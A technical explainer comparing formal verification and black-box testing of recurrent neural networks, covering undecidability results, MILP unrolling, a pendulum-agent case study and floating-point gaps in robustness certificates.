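# Verifying recurrent neural networks: formal methods and black-box testing compared

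## What it means to verify a recurrent network

A recurrent neural network (RNN) reads a sequence one element at a time and carries a vector of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. The hidden state serves as a memory, so the output at step 50 can depend on the input at step 3. A feed-forward network has no memory and computes each output from the current input alone. Verifying a network means proving that it has some precisely stated property, for instance that its output never exceeds a limit for any input in a given range. For a recurrent network, the proof has to cover every sequence of inputs the network could have read. Testing requires no proof. A tester runs the network on many sequences and looks for a failure.

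Transformers, which use attention to relate the elements of a sequence to one another, replaced RNNs in most language work after 2017, but RNNs are still in use. Google forecasts flash floods in cities with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a common type of RNN, which estimates the risk of a flood up to 24 hours ahead from weather data and local geography (Zlydenko and Cohen, 2026, *Protecting cities with AI-driven flash flood forecasting*). The river forecasts on the same public service, Flood Hub, also come from LSTMs, according to Google Research's *The next chapter in flood resilience*. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error which actions to take, an agent often sees only part of its surroundings, and a recurrent network lets it act on what it saw earlier. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement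 Learning* (Marzari and Marchesini, 2026) describes this use as widespread.

Recurrence has also returned to large language models. In July 2026, the Chinese laboratory Moonshot introduced Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model built on "Kimi Delta Attention". Despite its name, this is a recurrent layer with a fixed-size memory, and *Complex KDA* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) classes it as a linear RNN. Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, counts 69 such layers out of 93 in K3, and the same number in the November 2026 version, K3.1 Pro. The open-weight families Qwen3.5, Falcon-H1 and Jamba also mix attention with recurrent blocks. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, told two of these models to answer in a certain language, then erased either the recurrent state or the attention memory before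 asking a question. The models kept 70–80% of their accuracy at answering in the right language when only the recurrent state remained, but about 1% when only the attention memory did.

Verification has not yet scaled to networks of that size. Marzari and Marchesini note that most tools handle only feed-forward networks. *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* (Lin and Hong, 2026) presents a verifier for plain recurrent networks that classify small images and pen strokes.

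### The update and the output

The plain recurrent network, also known as a vanilla or Elman network, computes two things at each step t:

h_t = σ(W_h h_{t−1} + W_x x_t + b)

y_t = W_y h_t + b_y

Here x_t is the input vector, h_t the hidden state and y_t the output. The hidden state has n coordinates and starts from a fixed vector h_0, usually zero. The matrices W_h, W_x and W_y and the vectors b and b_y hold the weights, which are set by training and stay the same at every step. The activation function σ acts on each coordinate separately. Two common choices are tanh, which maps any number into the range from −1 to 1, and ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero.

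By step T, the first input has passed T times through σ, with a multiplication by W_h between passes. Any looseness in a bound on h_1 therefore carries into the bound on h_2, and so on to the end of the sequence. According to Lin and Hong, this accumulation is the main reason proofs fail for recurrent networks that are in fact safe.

LSTMs add gates. A gate is a vector of numbers between 0 and 1, computed from the current input and the previous hidden state, that multiplies another vector coordinate by coordinate and so lets through more or less of it. Besides h_t, an LSTM carries a cell state, which *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025) describes as a long-term memory. One gate scales down the old cell state, another scales what the new input adds to it, and another scales the part that appears in h_t. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) is a simplification: it merges the cell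 state with the hidden state and, as *Machine Learning* (2025) explains, reduces the three gates to two. Its update is a weighted average,

h_t = z_t ⊙ h_{t−1} + (1 − z_t) ⊙ h̃_t,

where ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate, z_t is a gate and h̃_t is a candidate for the new state. Where z_t is close to 1, the old value survives almost unchanged. The other gate shrinks the old state before it enters the candidate. For a verifier the trouble with gates is the multiplication, because both factors depend on the inputs, and the plain update has no such products.

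Unlike the plain update, the recurrent layers in language models also have no activation function around the old state. Siems and colleagues write them as H_t = A(x_t) H_{t−1} + B(x_t). For any fixed input, the update is linear in the old state, but the matrix A changes with the input.

### Signals and symbols

Some recurrent networks take real-valued signals as input, such as rainfall, audio or the position of a pen. Others take strings over a finite alphabet, where a "letter" may be a character, a word or an event in a log. Letters must first be turned into vectors, usually by one-hot encoding, which *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) defines formally. Each letter in an alphabet of m letters becomes a vector of m coordinates, with a 1 in the letter's own place and 0 elsewhere. With two letters, the vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1).

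A network that reads strings of symbols up to a fixed length has finitely many possible inputs. A two-letter alphabet has about two million strings of length 1 to 20, and running the network on all of them settles any question about its behavior on those strings. Exhaustive testing soon becomes impractical as the alphabet or the length grows (26 letters give about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ strings of length 10). A single real-valued input between −3 and 3 can take infinitely many values, so they cannot all be tested. In both cases the hidden state is a vector of real numbers, so even a network over two letters can run indefinitely without repeating a hidden state.

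### A network small enough to check by hand

Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, use a toy network with one hidden neuron as their running example. Its input is a single number between −3 and 3, and its update is

h_t = ReLU(h_{t−1} + x_t), with h_0 = 0 and output y_t = h_t.

The network is an accumulator that cannot go below zero. On the inputs 0.5, 1.5, −1, −3 it outputs 0.5, 2, 1, 0. At the last step the sum is 1 − 3 = −2, and ReLU turns it into 0.

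How large can the output get? The state before any step is never negative, and the input is at most 3, so h_{t−1} + x_t ≤ h_{t−1} + 3. The right-hand side is positive, so ReLU cannot lift the result above it, and h_t ≤ h_{t−1} + 3. Each step adds at most 3. Starting from 0, this gives

h_t ≤ 3t for every t.

The bound is exact because an input of 3 at every step produces 3t. A constant input c between 0 and 3 produces ct, so the network can output every number from 0 to 3t at step t, and no others. This interval is the network's reachable set at step t, which contains every value it can output at that step for the allowed inputs.

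### What one can ask of a network

A property has to be stated exactly before anyone can prove it. Bollig points out that nobody can define mathematically which pictures show a dog, and that an animal image classifier would be unnecessary if somebody could. The properties that can be stated exactly are narrower, and most work on recurrent networks concerns three kinds of them.

A network is locally robust on a sequence x_1, …, x_T at radius r if it gives the same answer for every sequence whose element at each step t lies within distance r of x_t. Suppose the accumulator labels a sequence "high" when its last output is at least 2. On the inputs 1, 1, 1 its last output is 3, so the label is "high". If every input may shift by up to r, the smallest possible last output is 3(1 − r), which is at least 2 as long as r is at most 1/3. The classifier is therefore robust on this sequence at radius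 0.3 but not at radius 0.4, since the inputs 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 give a last output of 1.8. Small changes add up because the radius applies at every step. Shifting each input up by 0.1 raises the last output by 0.3 after three steps and by 10 after a hundred. A proof of local robustness for 1, 1, 1 covers only the sequences within the chosen radius of it.

A safety bound over time covers a range of inputs and requires the output to stay within limits at every step up to a horizon T. For example, Jacoby and colleagues ask whether the accumulator's output stays below 16 for 5 steps when all inputs are in [−3, 3]. It does, since the output can reach at most 3 × 5 = 15. Six inputs of 3 bring the output to 18, so the same bound fails for T = 6 and also fails if no horizon is set. A bound of 3t on the output at step t holds at every step, so it needs no horizon.

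When a network R reads strings of symbols and classifies each one with a yes or no, the strings it accepts form its language, L(R). One can compare L(R) with a regular language, which is a set of strings that a finite automaton recognises. A finite automaton has a fixed number of states, moves between them as it reads letters, and accepts a string if it stops in a final state. Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2020), in *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, check whether L(R) ⊆ L(A), that is, whether the automaton A also accepts every string that the network accepts.

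Khmelnitsky and colleagues give the example of a network trained to recognise valid XML, a text format in which tags open and close nested sections. Valid XML is not a regular language, because a finite automaton cannot keep track of nesting of unlimited depth. But the weaker rule that every opening tag has a matching closing tag somewhere after it is regular, if the set of tag names is finite. A document that opens and closes one author tag, then opens a second that never closes, breaks this rule, so a network that accepts it is wrong. Checking inclusion, meaning that every string the network accepts satisfies the rule, catches only wrong acceptances. To look for wrong rejections, one takes an automaton for strings the network must accept and checks that the network rejects none of them. Khmelnitsky and colleagues prefer inclusion to full equality because the language of a trained network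 is rarely regular.

Inclusion sets no limit on the length of the strings, whereas local robustness takes its horizon from the given sequence.

### What a prover's answer means

Provers usually verify a property by searching for a violation. For the accumulator, Jacoby and colleagues write a query for five inputs in [−3, 3] that make the output at least 16 at some step. If no such inputs exist, the query is unsatisfiable and the property holds. Otherwise, the solver returns the inputs as a counterexample, which anyone can confirm by running the network.

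A verifier may also give up and answer "unknown". A method is sound if it is never wrong when it answers "the property holds", so a program that always answers "unknown" is sound but useless. A method is complete if, given enough time, it always decides whether the property holds. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, instead define completeness as answering "true" whenever the property is true. By that definition, a simple search for counterexamples that answers "true" whenever it finds none is complete, though it is not sound. No method can be complete in the stricter sense for recurrent networks in general, since Bollig proves that no algorithm can tell, for every ReLU network over a finite alphabet, whether it accepts any string at all.

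Many sound methods give up completeness for speed. They replace the exact reachable set with an over-approximation, a simpler set or model that contains everything the network can do and possibly more. If nothing in the over-approximation violates the property, neither does the network, but a violation in the over-approximation may be one the network cannot produce. Suppose a verifier of the accumulator records only that the state before each of the five steps lies in [0, 15]. This bound is correct, but it allows a state of 15 followed by an input of 3, which gives 18 and breaks the limit of 16. This counterexample is spurious because the network's state before step 5 is at most 12. With the interval [0, 12], the same reasoning gives at most 15, which proves the property.

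In larger networks nobody knows the exact set, so a failed proof can mean either that the network is unsafe or that the approximation is too loose. Lin and Hong's verifier therefore returns either "Verified" or "Unknown", and some of the sequences it marks "Unknown" are robust. Marzari and Marchesini see the same problem in reinforcement learning, where a box around the hidden states includes combinations of values that no run of the agent could produce.

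A sound proof applies to a mathematical model of the network. Szász and colleagues point out that verifiers reason about the network in exact arithmetic, while the deployed network rounds its numbers, and its results can depend on the order in which the hardware adds them.

### What a sampler's answer means

All the provers so far need white-box access because they read the weights and reason about the equations. With black-box access, a tester can only run the network on chosen inputs and see the outputs. Outside testers often have only black-box access, which works the same way for a plain network, an LSTM or a model of unknown design.

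The simplest black-box method is random sampling. The version that Khmelnitsky and colleagues describe draws strings at random, runs the network and the automaton on each, and stops if it finds a string that the network accepts and the automaton rejects. Such a string is a real violation. If a set number of draws turns up no violation, the program prints "Property satisfied". This result is weaker than a proof. It means that, with confidence 1 − δ, a randomly drawn string violates the property with probability below ε. The tester chooses ε and δ beforehand, and they determine the number of draws.

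The accumulator shows how much the two meanings can differ. Over six steps, the claim "the output stays below 16" is false. If the six inputs are drawn independently and uniformly from [−3, 3], the chance of a violation is 1 in 524,880, because the inputs must add up to at least 16 and so must all be close to 3. A tester who runs 10,000 such sequences has about a 98% chance of seeing no failure. After 10,000 runs without a failure, the tester can correctly state, with more than 99.99% confidence, that the probability of a violation is below 0.001, even though the claim is false.

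It also applies to only one input distribution. If the inputs come from [2, 3] instead, the chance of a violation is about 8%, and fifty runs will almost certainly include one. For strings, Khmelnitsky and colleagues by default pick each letter with equal probability and end the string with a fixed probability at each step. With a stopping probability of 0.1, the average length is 9 and fewer than three strings in 100,000 reach length 100, so sampling would miss a fault that appears only in long strings.

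Marzari and Marchesini argue that for agents with memory, the rate of failure is more useful to know than a yes-or-no verdict, which is the same for a controller that fails on one history in a million as for one that fails on one in three. Their argument is persuasive when the inputs come from something like the weather and the test distribution resembles it. It is much less persuasive when an opponent picks the inputs, because an opponent who knows the accumulator will send the six threes that make it fail.

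## Why no general method covers sequences of unlimited length

No program can decide, for every recurrent network that computes with exact numbers and every property, whether the property holds for sequences of all lengths. Rounding the numbers or limiting the length makes the question decidable, but every known method takes exponential time in the worst case.

### A stack stored in one number

In 1995, Siegelmann and Sontag proved that a recurrent network can simulate a Turing machine, an idealised computer with a finite program and an unlimited memory tape. Such a machine can carry out any computation an ordinary program can. Their network has rational weights and an activation function that clips values to the range 0 to 1. According to *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* (Chen, Gilroy and colleagues, 2017), a design with 886 hidden neurons can simulate any Turing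 machine, at one machine step per network step.

A fixed number of neurons can hold an unlimited tape because an exact fraction can have any number of digits. Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020), in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, explain that a single neuron stores a whole stack of bits as a number in base 4. (A stack is a list that changes only at its top.) Let the digit 1 stand for the bit 0 and the digit 3 for the bit 1, with the top of the stack first. A stack with a 1 on top of a 0 is then 3/4 + 1/16 = 13/16, and the empty stack is 0. If s is the stored number, the stack operations are:

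- add a bit b: s/4 + (2b + 1)/4
- read the top bit: clip(4s − 2)
- remove the top bit b: 4s − (2b + 1)
- test for an empty stack: clip(4s), which is 0 only if the stack is empty

Adding a 0 to the example gives 13/64 + 1/4 = 29/64. To read the top bit, the network computes 4 × 29/64 − 2 ≈ −0.19 and clips it to 0, the correct bit. Removing that bit gives 29/16 − 1 = 13/16 again. Reading works because a number with top digit 1 is always below 1/2 and a number with top digit 3 is at least 3/4. Ordinary binary has no such gap, because 0.0111…1 and 0.1 can be arbitrarily close, so no fixed set of weights could always tell them apart.

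Two stacks can represent a Turing machine's tape. One holds the symbols to the left of the head and the other holds the rest, so the network moves the head by moving a symbol from one stack to the other. A few more neurons store the current line of the program. ReLU networks can do this too, since clip(z) = ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1).

Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every machine, whether it ever stops. For each machine, there is a recurrent network that simulates it, reads the dummy letter a at each step, and accepts once the machine has stopped. This network accepts one of the strings a, aa, aaa, … exactly if the machine stops. A program that could decide, for every network, whether it ever reaches an accepting state would therefore solve Turing's problem, so reachability over unlimited steps is undecidable.

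Bollig proves the same limit using Post's correspondence problem. Given a list of pairs of bit strings, each with an upper and a lower string, the problem is to decide whether some sequence of pairs has upper strings that join into the same text as its lower strings. No program can do this for every list. In the network Bollig constructs, each input letter stands for one pair, and the hidden state stores two binary fractions, p for the upper text and q for the lower. The network computes ½(p + 1 − q), which equals 1/2 if the texts match. To show that the network never outputs 1/2, a verifier would have to rule out a match among infinitely many sequences.

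The limit applies only to proving that a property holds. For a finite alphabet, a program that runs the network on every string in order of length will eventually find any violation. If no violation exists, the program runs forever, and no other program can prove the absence of violations in every such case.

### Language models and automata

A recurrent language model gives a probability to each possible next symbol, and the probability of a string is the product of its symbols' probabilities. Unlike Siegelmann and Sontag's network, which keeps computing after its input ends, a language model stops at the last symbol. Chen and colleagues showed that most questions about single-layer ReLU language models with rational weights are still undecidable. No program can always tell whether two such models give every string the same probability, find the smallest equivalent model, or find the most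 probable string.

A program also cannot always tell whether a model is consistent, meaning that the probabilities of all finite strings add up to 1. Chen and colleagues build a model that simulates a computation while it predicts a's. As long as the computation runs, the probability of ending the string at step t is 1/(1 + e^{2(t+1)}). This shrinks so fast that all finite strings together get less than 15% of the probability. If the computation stops, the value of another neuron grows by 3 at each step and drives the probability of ending towards 1, so the probabilities of the finite strings add up to 1. A program that could always decide consistency could therefore also decide whether any computation stops, which no program can always do.

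For a model known to be consistent, a program can find the most probable string by listing strings until the remaining probability is smaller than that of the most probable string found so far. But that string can be longer than any computable bound.

Marzouk and de la Higuera extended these results to comparisons with finite automata. It is undecidable whether a ReLU language model and a probabilistic automaton define the same probabilities, or whether an ordinary finite automaton accepts any string to which the network gives at least a chosen weight. The second result is relevant to checking whether L(R) ⊆ L(A). This inclusion fails exactly when the network accepts a string that A rejects, and another finite automaton accepts exactly the strings that A rejects.

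All these theorems are about classes of networks. Any single network either has the property or lacks it. The hard cases in the proofs are networks with weights chosen by hand to simulate a computation, and the property may well be easier to decide for trained networks.

### What rounding changes

A deployed network stores each number in a fixed number of bits. If its hidden state consists of n numbers of b bits each, that state can take at most 2^(nb) values, so the network is in effect a finite automaton. Any string longer than 2^(nb) letters brings the network to some hidden state twice. Cutting out the letters between the two visits leaves a shorter string with the same final state. Therefore, if the network accepts any string, it accepts one of at most 2^(nb) letters, and a search up to that length determines whether it accepts any string at all.

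A network with four 8-bit hidden values has 2^32 states, about 4.3 billion, which a computer can check one by one. A network with 64 16-bit values is still modest in size but can have up to 2^1024 states, about 1.8 × 10^308. A search through these would run out of time long before it ran out of memory, because it can guess the input string letter by letter and store only the current state and a step counter.

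Limited precision also separates the common types of network. Marzouk and de la Higuera report a result by Weiss and colleagues that LSTMs can simulate counter machines, which are finite automata with added counters, while GRUs and simple Elman networks cannot. An LSTM can add 1 to its cell state at each step if its gates stay close to 1. A GRU's state is a weighted average of its old state and a candidate between −1 and 1, so it cannot keep growing. Plain networks with ReLU can also count. With a fixed number of bits, every counter has a maximum value, and Korsky and colleagues proved that ReLU networks and GRUs then have exactly the power of finite automata. Such an automaton can still be very large, since counting to 1,000 requires a separate state for each value.

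### A fixed number of steps

Over a fixed number of steps T, a network with n hidden ReLU neurons applies ReLU nT times. Each ReLU is either active, and passes its input on unchanged, or inactive, and outputs zero. For any given pattern of active and inactive ReLUs, every equation is linear, and a computer can quickly check whether any allowed input fits that pattern and violates the property. The difficulty is that there can be up to 2^(nT) patterns, which is 2^5 = 32 for the accumulator over five steps but 2^5000 for a network with 100 neurons over fifty.

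Problems whose solutions are quick to check belong to the class NP, and the hardest of them are called NP-complete. Every known algorithm for an NP-complete problem takes exponential time on some inputs. Bollig shows that finding a violation in a ReLU network is among these hardest problems by encoding 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. It asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause joins three conditions by "or". For inputs that are 0 or 1, the expression

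1 − ReLU(1 − x_1 − x_2 − x_3)

is 1 if at least one of the three variables is true and 0 otherwise. (For "not x_3", put 1 − x_3 in place of x_3.) Adding up k such expressions gives k only if every clause is true. To rule out fractional inputs, Bollig adds an output ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − x) − 0.5 for each variable, which is zero only at 0 and 1. A fast way to find inputs that produce these outputs would be a fast way to solve 3-SAT.

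A plain recurrent network can read all the variables in one input vector and compute the outputs in a single step, so the problem is hard even for T = 1. A longer horizon adds more ReLUs. Deciding whether a violation exists is NP-complete, and the complementary problem of proving that none exists is coNP-complete.

### Measuring how often a network fails

Computing the exact share of cases that violate a property is even harder. Marzari and Marchesini fix a reinforcement-learning agent's current observation and ask what volume of its possible hidden states leads to an undesired action. They show that this problem is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a 3-SAT problem, whereas NP problems only require deciding whether a solution exists.

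A volume can count the solutions of a logical formula. Each variable is a number between 0 and 1 that counts as true above 1/2. The condition "x is true" scores x − 1/2, and "x is false" scores 1/2 − x. Each clause gets the largest of its three scores, and the formula gets the smallest score of any clause. A ReLU network can compute these maxima and minima, and the result is positive exactly where the rounded values satisfy the formula. With m variables, the cube of possible values splits into 2^m equal boxes, one per assignment, so the volume with a positive score is the number of solutions divided by 2^m. For example, 7 of the 8 possible assignments satisfy the single clause "x_1 or x_2 or x_3", so its volume is 7/8.

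Marzari and Marchesini's proof needs only one time step, with the hidden state treated as an input, so the problem is hard even for the shortest sequence. The proof does depend on asking for the exact volume. Distinguishing a problem in 50 variables with no solutions from one with a single solution requires a volume accurate to 2^(−50), so the proof does not cover estimates within one percentage point.

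### State-space models

State-space models, the recurrent layers behind language models such as Mamba, use the linear update introduced earlier, h_t = A(x_t) h_{t−1} + B(x_t). *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* (Alsmann and Lange, 2025) shows that even with this linear update, it is undecidable in general whether a given model accepts any string at all.

The proof uses machines with two counters, which are as powerful as Turing machines. The model reads a string that is supposed to record a complete run of such a machine. The first layer sums the increases and decreases to get the counter values. Another layer stores earlier symbols in a fraction using the rule h_t = h_{t−1}/4 + x_t, much like the stack above, so a small feed-forward network can recover the previous machine state and check that each move is legal. The last layer counts the errors, and the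 model accepts if there are none and the run ends in the final state. Every recurrence is linear with a fixed matrix, and the feed-forward networks between the layers supply the nonlinearity.

Limiting the length or the precision makes the question decidable:

| Setting | Fixed matrix A | Diagonal matrix A(x_t) that depends on the input |
|---|---|---|
| Exact arithmetic | undecidable | undecidable |
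| Bits grow with the logarithm of the length | undecidable | undecidable |
| Limited string length | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Fixed number of bits | in PSPACE | PSPACE-complete from 6 bits |

PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, though possibly in exponential time. The entry for limited length assumes that complexity is measured relative to the limit itself. The logarithmic case is undecidable because slowly growing precision is enough to simulate the machine. For example, a counter that reaches a million needs only about 20 bits.

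Alsmann and Lange provide no verifier, but parts of such models can be certified. A single layer with a fixed matrix and a linear output is easy to check over a fixed number of steps, because without ReLUs the search for a violation is a linear program. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (Thapliyal, 2026) certifies a small classifier of this type. For its state matrix A and input matrix B, let ‖A‖ and ‖B‖ be the largest sum of absolute values in any row. If ‖A‖ is below 1 and each input coordinate changes by at most δ, no state coordinate changes by more than δ‖B‖/(1 − ‖A‖), however long the sequence. With ‖A‖ = 0.9 and ‖B‖ = 1, the limit is 10δ. Penalising larger values of ‖A‖ in training raised the certified share of toxic-comment examples from 41% to 59%.

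Mamba's matrix depends on the input, so this analysis does not apply to it. In *A Log-Timescale Perturbation Bound for Selective State Space Models*, Humphries and Midgley (2026) proved a bound for a single number in a Mamba-style state. The bound holds at every sequence length and, for small changes, is within a factor of about 2 of the best possible. They also bounded the change in the output of whole blocks in two small models trained on one day of stock-market orders, but those bounds were between 300,000 and 3.2 million times the largest changes their attacks found. Humphries and Midgley did not certify a complete model, so verifying a Mamba language model is still far from practical.

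### What remains possible

Proofs about particular networks are still possible despite undecidability. The bound h_t ≤ 3t for the accumulator holds for sequences of every length and follows from a few lines of algebra. Similar proofs exist for other networks, often based on a condition that each step preserves. Bollig also notes that verification is always decidable when every hidden neuron outputs only 0 or 1, because n such neurons have at most 2^n states even in exact arithmetic.

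A sound method that may return "unknown" does not have to decide every case. For a fixed horizon, NP-completeness describes the worst case, and experiments are needed to show how often trained networks come close to it.

Statistical claims avoid the limits in another way. A sampler that ends each string with a fixed probability can draw strings of any length, so a guarantee based on its samples covers all lengths, although very long strings are rarely drawn. The number of runs needed does not depend on the number of hidden states.

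## Exact checking over a fixed number of steps

Over a fixed horizon T, a recurrent network computes the same thing as a feed-forward network with one layer per step. Building that feed-forward network is called unrolling. One copies the update once for each step and feeds each copy's hidden state into the next. As *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation* (2025) explains, all the layers share the same weights, and programs that train recurrent networks commonly unroll them too. For the accumulator and T = 5, the copies are

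h_1 = ReLU(x_1)

h_2 = ReLU(h_1 + x_2)

h_3 = ReLU(h_2 + x_3)

h_4 = ReLU(h_3 + x_4)

h_5 = ReLU(h_4 + x_5)

Unrolling the network removes the loop without approximating anything. Any five inputs produce the same hidden states in both networks, so a proof about the unrolled network also holds for the accumulator on sequences of length five.

### One binary variable per ReLU

Apart from the ReLUs, these equations are linear. A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) is a list of linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. A MILP solver either finds values that satisfy the whole list or proves that none exist. To write h = ReLU(z) in this form, one needs a lower bound l < 0 and an upper bound u > 0 on z, and a variable d that is either 0 or 1:

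- h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z
- h ≤ u·d
- h ≤ z − l(1 − d)

If d = 1, the last line becomes h ≤ z, which together with h ≥ z gives h = z. If d = 0, the middle line gives h ≤ 0, so h = 0. The variable d therefore indicates whether the ReLU is active.

In the accumulator, z_t = h_{t−1} + x_t lies between −3 and 3t, so step t contributes the constraints h_t ≥ 0, h_t ≥ h_{t−1} + x_t, h_t ≤ 3t·d_t and h_t ≤ h_{t−1} + x_t + 3(1 − d_t). The check for whether the output can reach 16 at step 5 adds the input limits −3 ≤ x_t ≤ 3 and the violation h_5 ≥ 16. The violation contradicts h_5 ≤ 15·d_5, so the solver determines that no violating sequence exists. The queries for the four earlier steps have no solution for the same reason, which proves that the output stays below 16 for five steps.

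That proof was easy because the bounds were tight. It would have been harder with bounds of −100 and 100 at every step. A solver usually starts by letting each d take any value between 0 and 1, which gives an ordinary linear program that it can solve quickly. With the loose bounds, this relaxed problem allows h_1 = 51.5 for an input of 3 (at d_1 = 0.515), so it doesn't rule out an output of 16. The solver then has to split the problem into cases. If d_5 = 0, the output is 0. If d_5 = 1, the output is h_4 + x_5, and the solver splits on d_4, and so on back to the first step. This gives six cases, in which the output is at most 0, 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15. Together they prove the property, so the solver doesn't have to check all 32 patterns of active and inactive ReLUs.

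With a limit of 14 instead of 16, the query h_5 ≥ 14 has solutions. One solution has inputs (3, 3, 3, 3, 3), every d_t equal to 1, and hidden states 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15. Running the accumulator on these inputs confirms the violation.

A longer horizon makes the search harder because each step adds up to n binary variables, so the number of cases can reach the 2^(nT) patterns counted earlier. The bounds on z also tend to widen from layer to layer, which makes the relaxed problem less informative. Some ReLUs need no binary variable because their input cannot change sign. If the accumulator's inputs all lay between 1 and 3, for example, every ReLU would be active and the check would be a single linear program.

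The result applies only to the steps in the unrolled network. For example, the limit of 16 is proved for five steps but fails at step six. Checking step T + 1 requires adding a layer and solving again.

### An agent and its environment

Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues (2019) used unrolling to verify agents with memory in *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems*. They knew of no earlier method for verifying recurrent networks. Their agent is a ReLU network that acts on an environment in a closed loop. At each step it receives a full or partial observation and chooses an action based on all the observations so far. The action and the current state determine the next state. Only the initial state is free, and it determines every later input to the network. The initial states, observations and transitions must be expressible with linear constraints, so a nonlinear environment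 has to be approximated first.

The properties concern the state of the environment and take two forms. In the first, a condition C holds after exactly k steps. For a cart on a track, C might be that the cart is within 10 units of the start. In the second, C_2 becomes true within k steps and C_1 holds until then. A condition may join linear inequalities with "or" but not with "and", because the solver searches for violations, and negating an "or" gives a list of inequalities that must all hold.

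Standard feed-forward networks take all their inputs at the first layer, but a recurrent network needs x_5 only at step 5. The unrolled network must therefore carry later inputs forward until their turn comes. Akintunde and colleagues do this in two ways:

- Input on start multiplies every input by W_x in the first layer and carries the results forward.
- Input on demand carries the raw inputs forward and multiplies each by W_x when the network needs it.

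Input on start and input on demand give the same outputs, but input on start is larger when the hidden state is larger than the input. With 16 hidden neurons and two numbers per input, input on start carries 16 numbers for each waiting input, while input on demand carries two. Over eight steps, input on start carries 448 numbers in total and input on demand carries 56.

To check that C holds after k steps, the procedure starts with the constraints on the initial state. For each step, it adds constraints for the observation, the unrolled network and the transition. It then adds the constraint that C is false in the final state and runs the solver. Any solution contains a complete run from an allowed initial state to a violation, so a reported violation is real. Any violating run also satisfies every constraint, so if the solver finds no solution, no such run exists. The method is therefore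 sound and complete for the chosen number of steps.

For the "until" property, the procedure checks the runs that have not yet reached C_2. The property holds if none are left, and fails if C_1 is false in one of them or if some remain after k steps.

### The pendulum experiment

Akintunde and colleagues implemented the method in RNSVerify, a tool that uses the commercial MILP solver Gurobi. They tested it on an agent with 16 hidden neurons, trained to keep a pendulum upright by pushing it left or right with a fixed force. The pendulum starts between 0 and π/64 radians to the right of vertical, with an angular velocity between 0 and 0.3 that carries it further right. The property they checked is that after n steps the pendulum is less than ε to the left of vertical. Since a pendulum's motion is nonlinear, they replaced the original simulation with a ReLU network trained to approximate it.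 The results are exact for that approximation and apply to the original simulation only as far as the two agree.

For ε = π/70, about 0.045 radians, the property fails after three steps. RNSVerify returned a run in which the pendulum starts upright and at rest, and the agent pushes it left every time until it reaches −0.046. The times for the more lenient ε = π/10 were:

| Steps n | Variables, input on start | Variables, input on demand | Time, input on start | Time, input on demand |
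|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 736 | 620 | 0.052 s | 0.060 s |
| 4 | 2,494 | 1,590 | 2.578 s | 2.176 s |
| 6 | 5,788 | 3,008 | 73.97 s | 13.99 s |
| 7 | 8,171 | 3,915 | 54.30 s | 31.93 s |
| 8 | 11,130 | 4,970 | 693.2 s | 0.689 s |

At eight steps, input on demand was about a thousand times faster, although its problem still had nearly half as many variables. The most likely explanation is that the property stops holding at eight steps, which would also explain why input on demand's time fell from 31.93 seconds at seven steps to 0.689 at eight. Problem size alone does not explain either difference. The solver can stop as soon as it finds one violating run, but to prove the property it has to exclude all of them. For smaller values of ε, the same drop comes earlier, and for π/70 it comes at three steps, where the known violation is. Between four and seven steps, where the π/10 property probably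 still held, input on demand was only 1.2 to 5 times faster. Its time still grew about 130-fold between three steps and seven.

Akintunde and colleagues conclude that the tool scales well with the number of steps, n. The evidence is weak, since the longest run had eight steps and many of the fastest results are probably refutations. Part of the growth comes from their encoding, which adds a separate unrolling of length 1, 2, 3 and so on for each action the agent takes, so the number of variables grows with the cube of n. An encoding that defined each hidden state once and reused it at the next step would grow only in proportion to n, though the number of cases could still double with every ReLU.

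Later methods avoid unrolling. Star sets track the exact set of hidden states from step to step, and invariants can cover long sequences much faster than unrolling. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti) extends the verification of agents with memory to several agents at once and to properties with no time limit.

### Exact proofs and rounded arithmetic

All these verdicts assume exact arithmetic, and rounding in the deployed network can make them wrong. For example, when the accumulator receives ten inputs of 0.1 in 64-bit arithmetic, it outputs 0.9999999999999999. The computer stores 0.1 as a slightly larger number, so the exact sum of the stored inputs is just above 1, but rounding during the additions brings the result below 1. A proof that the output reaches 1 would be correct for exact arithmetic, but its conclusion would be false for the deployed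 program.

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) showed that an attacker can exploit this gap. They searched for inputs that a complete verifier had declared robust but that the executed network misclassified after an allowed change. The practical risk depends on where the weights come from. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested a robustness certifier with a machine-checked correctness proof on feed-forward image classifiers. For three normally trained networks, Murray found false certificates only at radii of about two millionths or less, and a search at the usual radii, 0.141 to 0.3, found none for ordinary test images.

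Murray then tampered with the weights by adding a constant of a million or more to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtracting its effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic the two changes almost cancel, but the rounding errors from the huge numbers remain. The altered digit classifier kept an accuracy of 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images. At least 24 of those certificates were false. For a classifier of small colour photographs, at least 370 certificates (7.9%) were false.

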